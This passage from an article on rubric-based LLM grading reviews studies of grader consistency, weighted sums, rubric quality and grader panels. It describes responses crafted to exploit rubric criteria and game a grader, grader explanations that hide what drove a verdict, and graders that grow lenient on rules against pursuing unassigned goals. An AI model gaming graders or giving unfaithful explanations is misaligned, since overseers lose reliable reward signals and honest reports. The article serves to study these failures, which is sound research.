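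In another respect the test is too harsh. The instructions told the grader to consider how much each criterion matters for the subject, so a grader could follow them by giving correctness more weight for code and style more weight for a poem. A regression with one set of weights for all 500 queries counts that as unexplained variation. The researchers also recorded "no preference" whenever they couldn't extract a verdict, which adds some noise. So the percentages overstate how far the graders strayed from the rubric, although it's hard to believe that varying weights account for 90%. The models are old, and newer ones may follow their own scores more closely.

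Individual verdicts that don't follow from the rubric can still produce a tidy ranking, so the problem is easy to miss in published results. Arena-Hard Auto converts the verdicts into an Elo-style ranking of models, and after that conversion the regression explained 99.8% of the variation.

Computing the total in code would necessarily reduce the unexplained share to zero, but it wouldn't fix the other problem that Feuer and colleagues found. Scores on supposedly different criteria rose and fell together, with rank correlations above 0.93 for most pairs. If scores for correctness, completeness and style always move together, a weighted sum of the three gives little more information than any one of them.

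*Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) had found a similar pattern in 12,000 judgements that GPT-4o made on the same benchmark. It used factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden variables behind many measured ones. The scores for correctness, completeness and style each had a loading of about 0.8 on a single factor, which the paper named "quality". A loading works much like a correlation, so all three scores mostly tracked the same thing.

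### The halo effect

One possible cause is the halo effect, in which a rater's general impression affects the scores for separate qualities. The psychologist Edward Thorndike documented it in people's ratings in 1920. In the painkiller case, a grader might like the warm opening of response A and then read "stick to the dose on the packet" generously. A weighted sum doesn't correct for this, because the impression has already changed the verdict that goes into the sum.

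A common precaution against halo effects is to ask the grader about one criterion per call, as *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) did in the main setting of its experiments. This may not be enough, since the grader still reads the whole response each time and can form the same impression. When Feuer and colleagues had graders score the criteria one by one, the scores changed a great deal, but the ranking of the models didn't.

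Scores may also move together because good answers tend to be good in several ways at once. A writer who knows the daily limits of both drugs, for example, probably also knows who should see a doctor. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) tried to separate the two explanations by testing twelve models on student essays and estimating how much overlap remained after allowing for real differences in ability. In the preregistered comparison, the models showed considerably more halo than people on average (about 0.26 against 0.15). The result reversed when the researchers calibrated models and people together. On one set of essays, the median model then scored 0.19 for halo, against 0.36 and 0.47 for the two human raters.

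The amount of halo measured depends on the calibration. The same people scored between 0 and 0.26 under one calibration and between 0.36 and 0.59 under the other, so halo figures from different studies can't be compared. A raw correlation of 0.93 can't show how much of the overlap is halo and how much is real.

### Graders with an answer key

*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) reports a much more encouraging result from testing graders on 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations. A strong model first read the exam papers and extracted a scoring standard for each question. Two cheaper models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, then answered the questions at three levels of reasoning effort. The same six configurations of model and effort graded every answer sheet three times, choosing one of the levels defined for each criterion.

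Lin added two sheets to check the scale. An empty sheet scored zero every time, and a sheet of official answers averaged 99% of full marks. For the models' answers, 95.6% of the variation in scores came from differences between the answers and only 0.2% from differences between the graders. The rest came from graders disagreeing about particular answers. More reasoning by the grader made almost no difference to its scores, and neither did using the more expensive models GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.

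The questions fell into four groups, depending on how much scoring guidance the examiners had published. Reliability in the table is the intraclass correlation, which is 1 if the graders are interchangeable and 0 if the score depends only on who graded. Disagreement is the average gap between the highest and lowest score for the same answer, and spread is the standard deviation of the answers' average scores. Both are fractions of full marks.

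| Published guidance | Reliability | Disagreement between graders | Spread between answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, or an official answer only | 0.466 | 0.080 | 0.043 |
| One criterion with two levels | 0.983 | 0.019 | 0.276 |
| One criterion with three or more levels | 0.953 | 0.092 | 0.221 |
| Two or more criteria | 0.944 | 0.085 | 0.233 |

Graders disagreed by about as much without a rubric, in the first row, as they did in the bottom two rows. The first row's figure is 0.466 because they gave every answer nearly the same mark. The questions in that group were also mostly free writing, and the answers may be harder to tell apart under any rubric.

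Lin tested this by removing parts of the guidance for the twelve questions in the bottom two rows. Without the criteria and levels, but with the official answer where the examiners had published one, reliability was 0.888, compared with 0.880 under the full rubric. Removing the official answer as well lowered reliability to 0.628 and raised the average score by 7 percentage points. So the graders agreed mainly because they had the official answer, and the criteria added little.

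A developer who words a criterion as "Gives the daily limit of each drug" leaves out the limits themselves, so a grader that gets one wrong could pass a response with the same mistake. The sodium bicarbonate rubric that Gunjal and colleagues used avoids this by stating the dose, about 150 milliequivalents. They also found that policies trained on rubrics a model wrote with a reference answer scored 35.9% on HealthBench, against 32.0% for policies trained on rubrics written without one.

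Human graders need a clear standard as well. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a survey of methods for grading open-ended legal answers, describes a German mock exam in which 15 or 16 people graded each script with a sample solution but no point scheme. On an 18-point scale, the highest and lowest grades for the same script were 6.5 points apart on average. The survey concludes that a rubric written for the task improves agreement between model and human graders more than anything else does.

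No person graded the answers in the Taiwanese experiment, so it shows that the graders agreed with one another, not that an examiner would agree with them. This is a particular worry for the essays, because the six models' essays scored within 0.04 of each other even with a 26-level rubric. Either the essays were equally good or the graders couldn't tell good prose from bad. The experiment doesn't contradict Feuer and colleagues, who asked whether one grader's overall verdict on open-ended queries follows from its own scores on broad criteria such as style.

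Ratings are less consistent when the criteria are looser. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) found that no model was acceptably consistent on every criterion tested. On one dataset, reliability ranged from 0.66 to 0.89 for helpfulness but from 0.40 to 0.68 for coherence. Describing the criteria in more detail made the scores considerably more consistent.

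A more detailed prompt can also change how strict a grader is. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten models judge whether answers to 600 questions were accurate. Detailed prompts lowered leniency, the readiness to accept an answer, by 28.9 percentage points, and switching models changed it by up to 56.1 points. Overall accuracy rarely changed, so these shifts mostly replaced one kind of error with another. When a rating is a weighted sum of a grader's scores, such shifts change the rating too.

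### What a fixed sum leaves out

Even with perfect verdicts, someone has to choose the weights. Gunjal and colleagues replaced their rubrics' numerical weights with fixed ones: 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones and 0.3 for optional ones. If the three painkiller criteria carried those labels, A would get 0.65 and B 0.85, doubling the gap between them without changing any verdict. Criteria about common mistakes got 0.9, although the model that wrote the rubrics had been told to give them 1 or 2 points and essential criteria 5.

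A sum also discards information because different sets of verdicts can produce the same total, as Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*. Under the painkiller rubric, a response that says only that most adults may take both drugs gets 5 points. A response that gives the limits and says who should ask a doctor, but never answers the question, also gets 5. GRPO would treat the two as equally good. The weights also reflect how important each criterion is, which has little to do with how well it separates the responses being compared. In the groups that Yazdani and colleagues examined, between 52% and 81% of criteria got the same verdict for every response. In a weighted sum, those criteria add the same amount to each rating, which GRPO then subtracts.

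Their solution comes from item response theory, which educational researchers developed for exams. It treats each criterion as an exam question with a difficulty b and a discrimination a, meaning how sharply it separates good responses from poor ones. If z is the quality of the response, then

P(response meets criterion k) = Φ(a_k × (z − b_k))

where Φ is the cumulative curve of the normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1. A response whose quality equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of meeting the criterion. The reward is the value of z that best explains all the verdicts together, which is the one that maximises

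sum of log P_k over criteria met + sum of log(1 − P_k) over criteria failed − z² / (2σ²)

The last term pulls the estimate towards 0, the average quality, and σ sets how strongly. A small neural network predicts a and b from the text of the prompt and the criterion, and keeps adjusting them during training.

In the painkiller example, suppose that all three criteria have a discrimination of 1, that σ is 1, and that the difficulties are −1 for the basic answer, 0 for the daily limits and 1 for naming who should ask a doctor. A then gets 0.37 and B gets 0.34. A rates higher because it met the hardest criterion, which is stronger evidence of quality in this model. The calculation doesn't use the weights of 5, 3 and 2.

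That is a serious drawback if the aim is consistency with stated grounds. Whoever wrote the rubric decided that the daily limits matter more than the advice about doctors, but the method can give the advice more weight than the limits because few responses include it. The rating still follows from the verdicts, but only when they are combined with difficulties that a network has learned. The fitted weights of Mu and colleagues differ in this respect because they were fitted to examples that came from the written policy.

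The practical gains are modest so far. Training Qwen3.5-4B with the new reward instead of the weighted sum raised the share of criteria its responses met by 1.7 percentage points, averaged over four datasets. The gain was up to 5.6 points on criteria that the untrained model often failed. With two other policies, the overall difference was −0.2 and +0.1 points, and each figure comes from a single training run. The method can also check only the most informative criteria. Judging half of the criteria produced nearly the same results as the weighted sum with all of them, though each rating then rests on only half of the stated grounds.

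The method assumes that all the criteria reflect one underlying quality and that a better response is more likely to meet each one. This is reasonable when the criteria are three facts about painkillers. It would fail for a rubric that rewards both brevity and full detail, because improving on one tends to worsen the other.

The experiments also suggest that separate verdicts can be consistent. When GPT-5.5 judged the same criterion on the same response three times, on average only 1.27% of its verdicts differed from the majority. These verdicts were far more consistent than the choices between pairs of similar answers that Feng and colleagues tested, although the 1.27% figure measures only repetition, on narrower questions and with a newer model.

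### Rubrics that are consistently wrong

A bad rubric does more harm when graders follow it closely, because every rating repeats the same mistake. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rubric that asks for a "helpful, factual, and clear" answer. A grader might use it to reward a fluent reply that invents a 60-day return period when the shop's policy allows 30 days. Several graders could make the same mistake, so their agreement wouldn't reveal it.

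Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, propose checking the rubric itself before anyone uses it. They list nine faults, including missing criteria, subjective language, criteria that combine several requirements, and weights that don't match importance. One of their checks, the content validity ratio, dates from 1975. A panel of N experts votes on whether each criterion is essential, and if n of them say yes, the ratio is

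(n − N/2) / (N/2)

The score runs from −1 to 1. Four votes out of five give 0.6, and two out of five give −0.2. A mistaken criterion such as "tells users never to combine the drugs" should get a low score if the panel knows the subject.

The same votes can be used to test the weights. They came from a panel of five expert roles, all played by GPT-5.5. In 10 of 48 rubrics written by human experts, the criteria that the panel considered less essential carried more points. The human experts may have weighted their rubrics badly, or the model may have misjudged what matters in their work.

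Another check, failure score retention, measures how much of the total a response can keep after failing one essential criterion. If all three painkiller criteria are essential, a response can keep 0.8 of the total, as B does despite never saying who should ask a doctor first. Whether 0.8 is too generous is a medical question, but the calculation at least shows the rubric's writer what the weights allow.

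Asking a model to review the rubric is a poor substitute for these measurements. Aich and colleagues damaged sound rubrics and asked Claude Opus 4.8 to name the fault. It was right 56.7% of the time and recognised only 18% of the undamaged rubrics as sound. A simple classifier that used the measurements was right 75% of the time, although it had the advantage of comparing each damaged rubric with its original.

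Roy and colleagues tested the rubric and the grader together on four things: whether the criteria are well formed, whether graders agree, whether the ratings predict human preferences, and whether a response can get a high score while violating the purpose of a criterion. They compared six ways of producing general rubrics, and none was best on all four. The rubrics with the highest agreement between graders were not the best at predicting human preferences.

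For the last test, one model wrote responses designed to exploit a criterion, and another checked whether the high-scoring ones were really exploits. The attacks succeeded 46.4% of the time. Rewriting the criteria reduced that to 36.0%, while agreement between graders barely changed (from 0.531 to 0.519), so measuring agreement alone would have missed the improvement. Some rewrites capped the scores of responses with a certain fault, or stopped points earned elsewhere from making up for it. A developer could use a rule like that to cap B's rating until B includes the missing advice, which a plain weighted sum can't do.

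Requiring quoted evidence checks the grader's verdicts, not the rubric. The grader has to copy the passage that meets each criterion, and a program confirms that the passage occurs in the response. This prevents the grader from crediting text that isn't there. It can't do much more, because, as Nagl puts it, "a quote shows the passage, not that the criterion is met". For example, "Stick to the dose on the packet" does appear in A, but it doesn't give the daily limits.

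A weighted sum over any fixed list can also easily break two rules of German examination law. An examiner must not mark a defensible solution as wrong because it differs from the model answer, and must not penalise the same error twice. The answer that asks about liver disease before giving any limits would lose 3 points for a defensible choice. Under the sodium bicarbonate rubric, an answer with one slip in multiplication could lose 5 points for applying the formula and another 3 for showing the correct calculation. Nagl suggests writing alternative solutions into the rubric, flagging any that nobody foresaw, and judging later steps by the candidate's own earlier result. The survey found no tests of model graders on either problem.

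## Rules judged one at a time, all together, and by several graders

A weighted sum requires a verdict on each criterion. A developer can have the grader judge one criterion per call or the whole list in a single call. Judging the whole list at once is far cheaper. With 57 rules, judging them separately takes 57 calls for each response and 912 for a GRPO group of 16. If the grader applies each rule the same way in both settings, the choice affects only the cost.

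### The same rules, alone and in a list

Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) found in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* that the choice also affects the verdicts. They cut OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules of conduct for its models, down to 57 short rules such as "Be warm", "Do not lie" and "Comply with applicable laws". Six graders, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, judged 500 scenarios, each with a user's message and an AI model's response. About a third of the scenarios came from WildChat (real ChatGPT conversations), about a third from WeirdChat (a catalogue of odd AI behaviour), and the rest from Zhang and colleagues' (2025) stress tests of model specifications.

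The graders had to decide whether a response violated a rule, and could answer yes (1), unsure (1/2) or no (0). Liao and colleagues call a grader consistent if its verdict V on the whole ruleset equals the highest of its verdicts on the single rules:

V(ruleset) = max(V(rule 1), V(rule 2), ..., V(rule 57))

So breaking one rule breaks the ruleset. If the grader finds no rule broken but is unsure about at least one, it should also be unsure about the ruleset. The inconsistency rate is the share of scenarios where the two sides of the equation differ. It was roughly 10–30% for two randomly picked rules, depending on the grader, and 40–80% for all 57.

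In one scenario, a parent worn out by bedtime battles asked whether melatonin was safe for a 10-year-old, and wanted a simple answer without a lecture about consulting doctors. The response called melatonin generally safe for short-term use, gave a dose, and recommended trying it for a few weeks. When Claude Haiku 5.5 was given only the rule against regulated advice, it found a violation because of the specific dose and the personal recommendation. When it was given all 57 rules, it found no violation and treated the missing advice to ask a paediatrician as a minor concern at most. Similarly, a grader given only that rule might count the daily limits in an answer about painkillers as regulated advice, even though they earn B 3 points under the rubric.

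Liao and colleagues also had the graders write down a verdict on every rule before giving an overall verdict. The overall verdict almost always matched the verdicts on the individual rules, so the graders combined them correctly and had grounds for the overall verdict. But these rule verdicts differed from those the same grader gave when it judged one rule at a time. Depending on the grader, 65% to 79% of rules had significantly different violation rates in the two settings, and in nearly all of these cases the grader was more lenient when it judged the full ruleset.

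Many of the largest shifts were on style rules, such as "Be creative" and "Be concise and conversational". But all six graders also became more lenient about "No other objectives", which forbids a model to pursue goals that nobody gave it. Some of the shifts were on rules that the Model Spec ranks as "root", such as "Act within an agreed-upon scope of autonomy". No developer or user can override a root rule.

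Shorter lists have the same problem. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation*, use the term rubric interference when the verdict on one criterion depends on which others are graded with it. They test for it by lengthening the list, comparing a short list with a longer one that contains it, shuffling the order, and adding criteria from unrelated conversations. On medical conversations from HealthBench, the open model Qwen3-32B gave 89% of criteria the same verdict whether it graded them alone or in the list. Random variation can't explain all of the disagreements, since repeated runs in the same setting agreed at least 98% of the time.

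### Whether the lenient reading is a mistake

A lawyer might defend the lenient graders. Liao and colleagues quote two principles of statutory interpretation, that a text "must be construed as a whole" and that its readers should make its provisions compatible. Their ruleset needs to be read this way. "Be concise and conversational" comes right after "Be thorough but efficient, while respecting length limits", and a grader who sees only the rule about being concise may well decide that a careful answer about drug interactions breaks it. "Be creative", read alone, counts against any plain statement of fact. For rules like these, the verdict a grader gives after seeing the full ruleset is probably better.

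Other shifts are harder to defend. In one scenario, a passenger who felt "a bit buzzed" asked whether to take the wheel from a much drunker husband, and the response said yes, immediately. When GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, was given only the rule against encouraging illicit behaviour, it found a violation. When it was given all the rules, it described the advice as encouraging "safe behavior". In the explanation that Liao and colleagues print, the model doesn't weigh the rule against any other.

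Judging a rule alone can also make a grader too strict. A user who felt that nothing was real asked for proof of being alive, and the response suggested, among other things, lightly touching the back of the throat with a toothbrush handle to trigger the gag reflex. Given only the rule about preventing imminent real-world harm, Google's Gemma-4-31B went back and forth before deciding that the response violated it, though many people would disagree.

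Liao and colleagues accept that rules can qualify one another, but they want the people who write a ruleset to specify how. The US Constitution, for example, puts federal law above state law, and the original Model Spec has five levels of authority. Adding those levels to the prompt lowered inconsistency for three graders, raised it for two and made no clear difference for the sixth.

The team then counted only the cases where a grader's overall judgment missed a violation of a root rule, or where the grader reported a violation overall that no single-rule verdict supported. Every grader still failed on at least 20% of scenarios. A lower rule can't excuse a breach of a root rule, so the lawyer's defence is much weaker here, although the 20 root rules may still qualify one another.

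### How false alarms add up

The inconsistency rate has a weakness of its own. Suppose a response is blameless and the grader checks the 57 rules in separate calls, each with a 2% chance of a false alarm. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.98^57 ≈ 0.68

With two rules, the chance of at least one false alarm is only 4%. A grader that correctly clears blameless responses when it sees the whole ruleset would still count as inconsistent on 68% of them. So the rise in inconsistency with the number of rules isn't evidence that a longer ruleset distorts each rule more. The figure for root rules has the same problem, because 20 checks with a 2% error rate produce at least one false alarm 33% of the time.

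Small differences add up in the results of Yu and colleagues, who used at most ten criteria per response. If 89% of verdicts match and mismatches are independent, all ten verdicts should match about 30% of the time. For Qwen3-32B, every verdict matched on 36% of responses.

Two checks by Liao and colleagues answer part of this objection. The first compares results for the same rule judged alone and in the list, so errors can't accumulate across rules. If false alarms were equally common in both settings, the differences would have no consistent direction, but they lean heavily towards leniency. The second check addresses chance variation. The researchers ran every call five times, and when they counted a rule as broken only if at least three runs agreed, the inconsistency rate barely changed.

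Neither check can detect an error that a grader makes every time. If Gemma always treats a toothbrush as an imminent danger, all five runs will return the same false alarm. Finding out which way of judging is right requires knowing whether the response really broke the rule, and the Model Spec doesn't include the correct verdicts.

*RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 3,486 labelled cases, each with an instruction, a response and one criterion. It reports that graders were more accurate when given one criterion at a time than when given the whole checklist, but the way the benchmark was built favours that result. Four models first judged each whole checklist, and the team discarded every criterion on which all four agreed, which left cases that are hard to judge with the whole checklist. The same models then judged the disputed criteria individually, and two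 stronger models settled any remaining disagreements. People who labelled a sample of 160 cases agreed with the models' labels 85% of the time.

On the 1,452 hardest cases, GPT-4o had a balanced accuracy of 56%, where guessing gives 50%. OpenAI's o3 reached 85%, but it was one of the two models that settled the labels. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had no part in settling them, reached 83%.

*MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2026) uses human labels for all 653 of its criteria. One task asks for two sentences without the letter "e", and the response breaks that rule by including "A fox hops near a lone tree." The annotators agreed closely (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement). But the graders saw all the criteria for a response at once, so this benchmark doesn't show which way of judging is right either.

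A grader's leniency can go unnoticed when most criteria are met. People marked 85% of the criteria as met, so a grader that passed everything would be right 85% of the time. Lee and colleagues found that a grader with good overall accuracy could still miss the rarer cases where a response failed a criterion or met it only in part. The more accurate graders weren't always more stable, so the link Feng and colleagues found between accuracy and stability has exceptions.

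### Prompts and training

The simplest remedy is to tell the grader to go through the rules one by one. Liao and colleagues compared three prompts. In the first, they asked the grader only whether the response violated the ruleset. In the second, they told it to consider each rule before answering, and in the third, they made it write a verdict on each of the 57 rules. The table gives the inconsistency rate under each prompt.

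| Grader | Plain | Told to consider each rule | Made to list every verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-32B | 75.1% | 72.4% | 65.6% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 72.0% | 66.3% | 72.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 62.8% | 51.2% | 47.2% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 58.6% | 58.4% | 61.5% |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 44.2% | 38.2% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.6% | 41.2% | 40.0% |

Requiring graders to list every verdict made three of them more consistent than they were under the plain prompt, made two less consistent and left Gemma unchanged. Under the plain prompt, some graders skipped rules. Gemma usually examined only the most suspect ones, and Muse-Glimmer seemed to pick them at random. Requiring the list should prevent skipping, but inconsistency stayed between 40% and 72%, so skipping can't be the main cause.

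Training worked better. Liao and colleagues used GRPO to bring Gemma's overall verdicts into line with its own single-rule verdicts. Before training, they ran each single-rule check twice and used the results as estimates of probability. The reward for an overall verdict was the estimated probability that it matched the maximum of the single-rule verdicts:

reward for "yes" = 1 − product over all rules of P(verdict on rule k isn't "yes")

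reward for "no" = product over all rules of P(verdict on rule k is "no")

The remainder went to "unsure". Smaller rewards encouraged complete lists, and a penalty kept the single-rule verdicts close to the originals. On scenarios the model hadn't trained on, inconsistency fell from 70.9% to 37.5%. Training changed 36.4% of overall verdicts but only 3.7% of single-rule verdicts. Gemma's reasoning about the full ruleset also grew by more than a third.

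However, this reward trains the grader to repeat false alarms. If one rule gets a "yes" on one of its two runs and every other verdict is "no", then "yes" and "no" earn 0.5 each. With two such rules, "yes" earns 0.75, so the grader learns to fault a response because of two stray verdicts in 114 calls.

Gemma still gave all three answers after training, but Qwen3-8B, trained with the same recipe, almost always answered "yes" about the full ruleset. This made Qwen3-8B much more consistent by this measure, though it would be nearly useless as a reward model. Liao and colleagues leave to future work how more consistent reward models affect the policies they train.

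Yu and colleagues train the grader on its explanations instead of its overall verdict. They use a form of self-distillation, in which a model learns from a copy of itself. The copy, called the teacher, changes only slowly during training.

1. The grader judges all the criteria in one call and writes an analysis of each.
2. A program cuts the output into one segment per criterion.
3. The teacher processes each segment with only that criterion in view, and computes how probable each successive piece of text is.
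4. Training moves the grader's own probabilities towards the teacher's.

Training minimises the sum

L = L_distill + 0.4 × L_preserve

The first term measures the gap between the two sets of probabilities over the analyses. The second keeps the verdicts and formatting close to what the teacher would write when given the full list. During training, the criteria appear in random order, sometimes with irrelevant ones added, so that the grader learns to ignore the order and the irrelevant criteria.

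The next table shows the share of responses for which both ways of judging gave all the same verdicts, before and after training. ResearchQA contains scientific questions, and FLASK tests general skills with three criteria per response.

| Grader | HealthBench | ResearchQA | FLASK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8% → 18% | 12% → 34% | 24% → 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 22% → 34% | 22% → 59% | 41% → 52% |
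| Qwen3-14B | 34% → 38% | 23% → 52% | 41% → 55% |
| Qwen3-32B | 36% → 36% | 25% → 42% | 41% → 59% |

Gains were smaller on HealthBench, the closest of the three to the painkiller case, and the largest model showed none. Ordinary training on the one-at-a-time answers also worked, making Qwen3-14B about as consistent on ResearchQA as self-distillation did, with 91% of single verdicts matching against 90%. But self-distillation changed fewer of the model's original one-at-a-time verdicts, 7.5% compared with 10.8%.

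Both teams use the single-rule verdicts as their standard. Yu and colleagues chose them because they are stable and need no human labels, but neither property makes them correct. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that training the single-rule verdicts to match the overall verdict would be equally valid.

### Rewriting the rules

Another possibility is that the rules are at fault. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) calls ambiguity a central obstacle to making AI systems follow rules written in ordinary language. Legal systems deal with ambiguity both when legislators and agencies write the rules and when judges apply them, but the usual methods of training AI models don't address it at either stage. For the first stage, the paper tests a procedure that repeatedly rewrites the rules to make them less ambiguous. For the second,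 it tests prompts based on legal principles of interpretation, which are meant to narrow a grader's discretion. It reports "initial promise".

Liao and colleagues built on this with a program called RuleForge, in which one model rewrites the ruleset and another invents scenarios that remain ambiguous under it. To measure ambiguity, they give Gemma twelve different instructions on how to interpret rules and treat the results as the verdicts of a panel. If p(v) is the share of the panel that returns verdict v, the ambiguity of a scenario is the entropy

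H = −sum over verdicts of p(v) × log₂ p(v)

This measure is 0 if all twelve agree and 1 if six answer "yes" and six "no". The aim is to find the ruleset with the lowest total when its ambiguity in the worst scenario is added to a penalty for departing from the original's intent.

Many of the changes were small. In one version "Be creative" became "Provide original and inventive responses when the prompt calls for imagination or creativity", so the rule no longer counts against a plain answer about painkillers. The rewritten rulesets also gained rules that state what takes priority in a conflict. Liao and colleagues ran the program ten times and tested the two rulesets with the highest training rewards. With the same grader, 17.8% and 21.4% of held-out scenarios went from inconsistent to consistent, while 4.0% went the other way.

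The two rulesets settle the most important conflict in opposite ways. The first puts the user's explicit instructions ahead of the safety and legal rules, while the second puts the safety and legal rules ahead of everything else. If a response helps with something illegal because the user asked, a grader should excuse it under the first ruleset and condemn it under the second.

Both versions got a perfect score for preserving the intent of the original list, which had no stated priorities. Both also made the grader more consistent, so consistency alone isn't enough to choose between them. Liao and colleagues consider both interpretations valid, but insist that the people who design a ruleset should choose its hierarchy and check anything RuleForge produces.

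### Different graders, same rubric

Changing the grader can change the outcome of training even when the wording stays fixed. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Base, separately with five graders that used the same medical rubrics and prompt. The resulting policies scored between 0.296 and 0.339 on HealthBench, up from 0.257 before training. The gap between the policies trained with the best and worst graders was slightly larger than the gain from training with the worst one. Each grader gave one score for a whole rubric, so the graders may have differed in how they read the criteria, in how they weighed them, or in preferences unrelated to the rubric.

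Averaging two graders, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-V3.1, gave a policy that scored 0.307, between the scores obtained with each grader alone (0.296 and 0.338).

A majority vote among graders can also be less accurate than the best single grader. Pan and colleagues compared four graders with human labels on 506 cases chosen to be contentious. When all four agreed, they were right 96.6% of the time. When they split, the majority was right 69.5% of the time, while the best single model was right 79.9% of the time. Accuracy on the split cases rose to 85.4% when two further models read the graders' explanations and had to reach the same verdict independently.

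Liu and colleagues did better by disregarding the ratings when the two graders disagreed strongly. If the two ratings of a response differ by more than 30% of the scale, the response gets the average reward of its group, so it gives GRPO no training signal. This affected only about 5% of responses and raised the score from 0.307 to 0.347.

They also tried weighting each grader by its confidence. A grader that rates from 1 to 5 assigns a probability p(k) to each rating k, from which they calculate its expected rating E and its confidence c:

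E = sum of k × p(k)

c = 1 / (1 + variance), where the variance is the sum of (k − E)² × p(k)

The reward is the average of the graders' expected ratings, weighted by c and scaled down to a maximum of 1. For example, a grader that splits its probability equally between 2 and 4 has a variance of 1, so it counts half as much as a grader that is certain of 3. The weighting didn't help alone (0.330), but together with the filter it gave the best result, 0.364.

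GPT-4o-mini graded this test and was also one of the graders used in training, so some of the gain may not carry over to other graders. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions with known answers, the best combination scored 0.412, barely above the best single grader's 0.406.

Filtering also leaves ambiguous criteria in the rubric. Two graders are likely to disagree on such criteria, for example over whether "stick to the dose on the packet" counts as giving the daily limits. Dropping the response keeps a doubtful signal out of training, but the policy then learns nothing from that response.

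### Majorities that contradict each other

A panel can contradict itself even if every member is consistent. Suppose three graders check response B about painkillers against two rules, one against giving regulated advice and one about preventing harm. Grader 1 thinks stating the daily limits is regulated advice. Grader 2 has no objection to the limits, but thinks the response breaks the rule about harm because it doesn't say who should ask a doctor. Grader 3 finds nothing wrong.

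| | Rule 1 broken? | Rule 2 broken? | Ruleset broken? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader 1 | yes | no | yes |
| Grader 2 | no | yes | yes |
| Grader 3 | no | no | no |
| Majority | no | no | yes |

Each grader satisfies Liao and colleagues' condition, since its verdict on the ruleset equals the highest of its verdicts on the rules. The panel doesn't, because a two-to-one majority finds that the ruleset is broken even though two-to-one majorities find that each rule is not. Theorists of group decisions call this the discursive dilemma. Training the individual graders to be more consistent won't remove it, because each already combines its own verdicts correctly.

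A long ruleset gives graders more ways to reach the same verdict for different reasons. If three graders each find just one of the 57 rules broken, and each picks a different rule, they all agree that the response violates the ruleset, but no rule gets more than one vote. The entropy that RuleForge tries to reduce is calculated only from the overall verdicts, so it would be 0 for this panel. A ruleset could therefore look unambiguous even when no two graders agree on which rule was broken.

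Weighted sums avoid the dilemma if the developer averages the graders' verdicts instead of taking a majority vote. Suppose one grader in three accepts "stick to the dose on the packet" as giving the daily limits. The three ratings for response A are then 1.0, 0.7 and 0.7, which average 0.8. Averaging the verdicts first gives A one third of the 3 points for that criterion, for the same rating of (5 + 1 + 2) / 10 = 0.8. A majority vote on each criterion would give 0.7. Averaging doesn't help when breaking any one rule breaks the ruleset. In the table, the average verdict is 1/3 on each rule and 2/3 on the ruleset, so the highest single-rule average still doesn't match the overall one.

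The developer then has to choose whether the panel votes on each rule or on the ruleset as a whole. If it votes on each rule and a program combines the results, B passes, although two of the three graders would reject it. If it votes on the whole ruleset, B fails, although no majority thinks B broke any particular rule. Only the first procedure gives a verdict that follows from grounds the panel accepts, so it is the better choice for most rules. For a rule such as "Do not encourage self-harm", a developer might reasonably let a single grader's objection hold the response back until a person reviews it.

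## Whether the verdict follows from the written explanation and was produced by it

A grader's explanation can support its verdict but be unfaithful, meaning that it omits what actually produced the verdict. Suppose the prompt for the painkiller comparison ends with a line saying that a pharmacist wrote response B. The grader picks B "because it gives the daily limit of each drug". Anyone who read that would expect B to win. The developer then changes the line to say that the pharmacist wrote response A, and the grader picks A "because it names the people who should ask a doctor first". Both explanations support their verdicts and describe the responses accurately, but neither mentions the pharmacist, even though that line was the only part of the prompt that changed.

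Researchers can test whether a verdict follows from the written explanation by reading the explanation. To test whether the explanation is faithful, meaning that it produced the verdict, they have to change something and run the grader again, because an unfaithful explanation can read exactly like a faithful one.

### Recovering the verdict from the explanation

*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) tests in detail whether graders' explanations support their verdicts, using 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages. For each pair, a person chose A, B or a tie on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality, and wrote a reason for each choice. Twelve graders judged the same pairs. In two of the settings, they had to write a one- or two-sentence explanation before each verdict.

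The researchers then used a natural-language-inference model, which estimates whether one text follows from another, to work out which verdict each explanation implied:

1. A program separates the explanation from the grader's final verdict.
2. The inference model reads the explanation without the instruction or the responses. It estimates how strongly the explanation implies each of three sentences: that A is better, that B is better, and that they are equally good.
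3. The sentence with the highest estimate is the implied verdict.
4. The program compares the implied verdict with the one the grader gave.

The resulting score, self-consistency, gives the three possible verdicts equal weight:

self-consistency = [P(implied A | verdict A) + P(implied B | verdict B) + P(implied tie | verdict tie)] / 3

Without the equal weighting, a grader that called nearly every pair a tie on safety could get a high score from ties alone. Random guessing would score 33%. The table also shows how often the explanation implied the person's verdict.

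| Source of the explanation | Implies the grader's own verdict | Implies the person's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.9% | 58.3% |
| GPT-5 | 77.9% | 54.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 75.8% | 52.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 73.0% | 52.4% |
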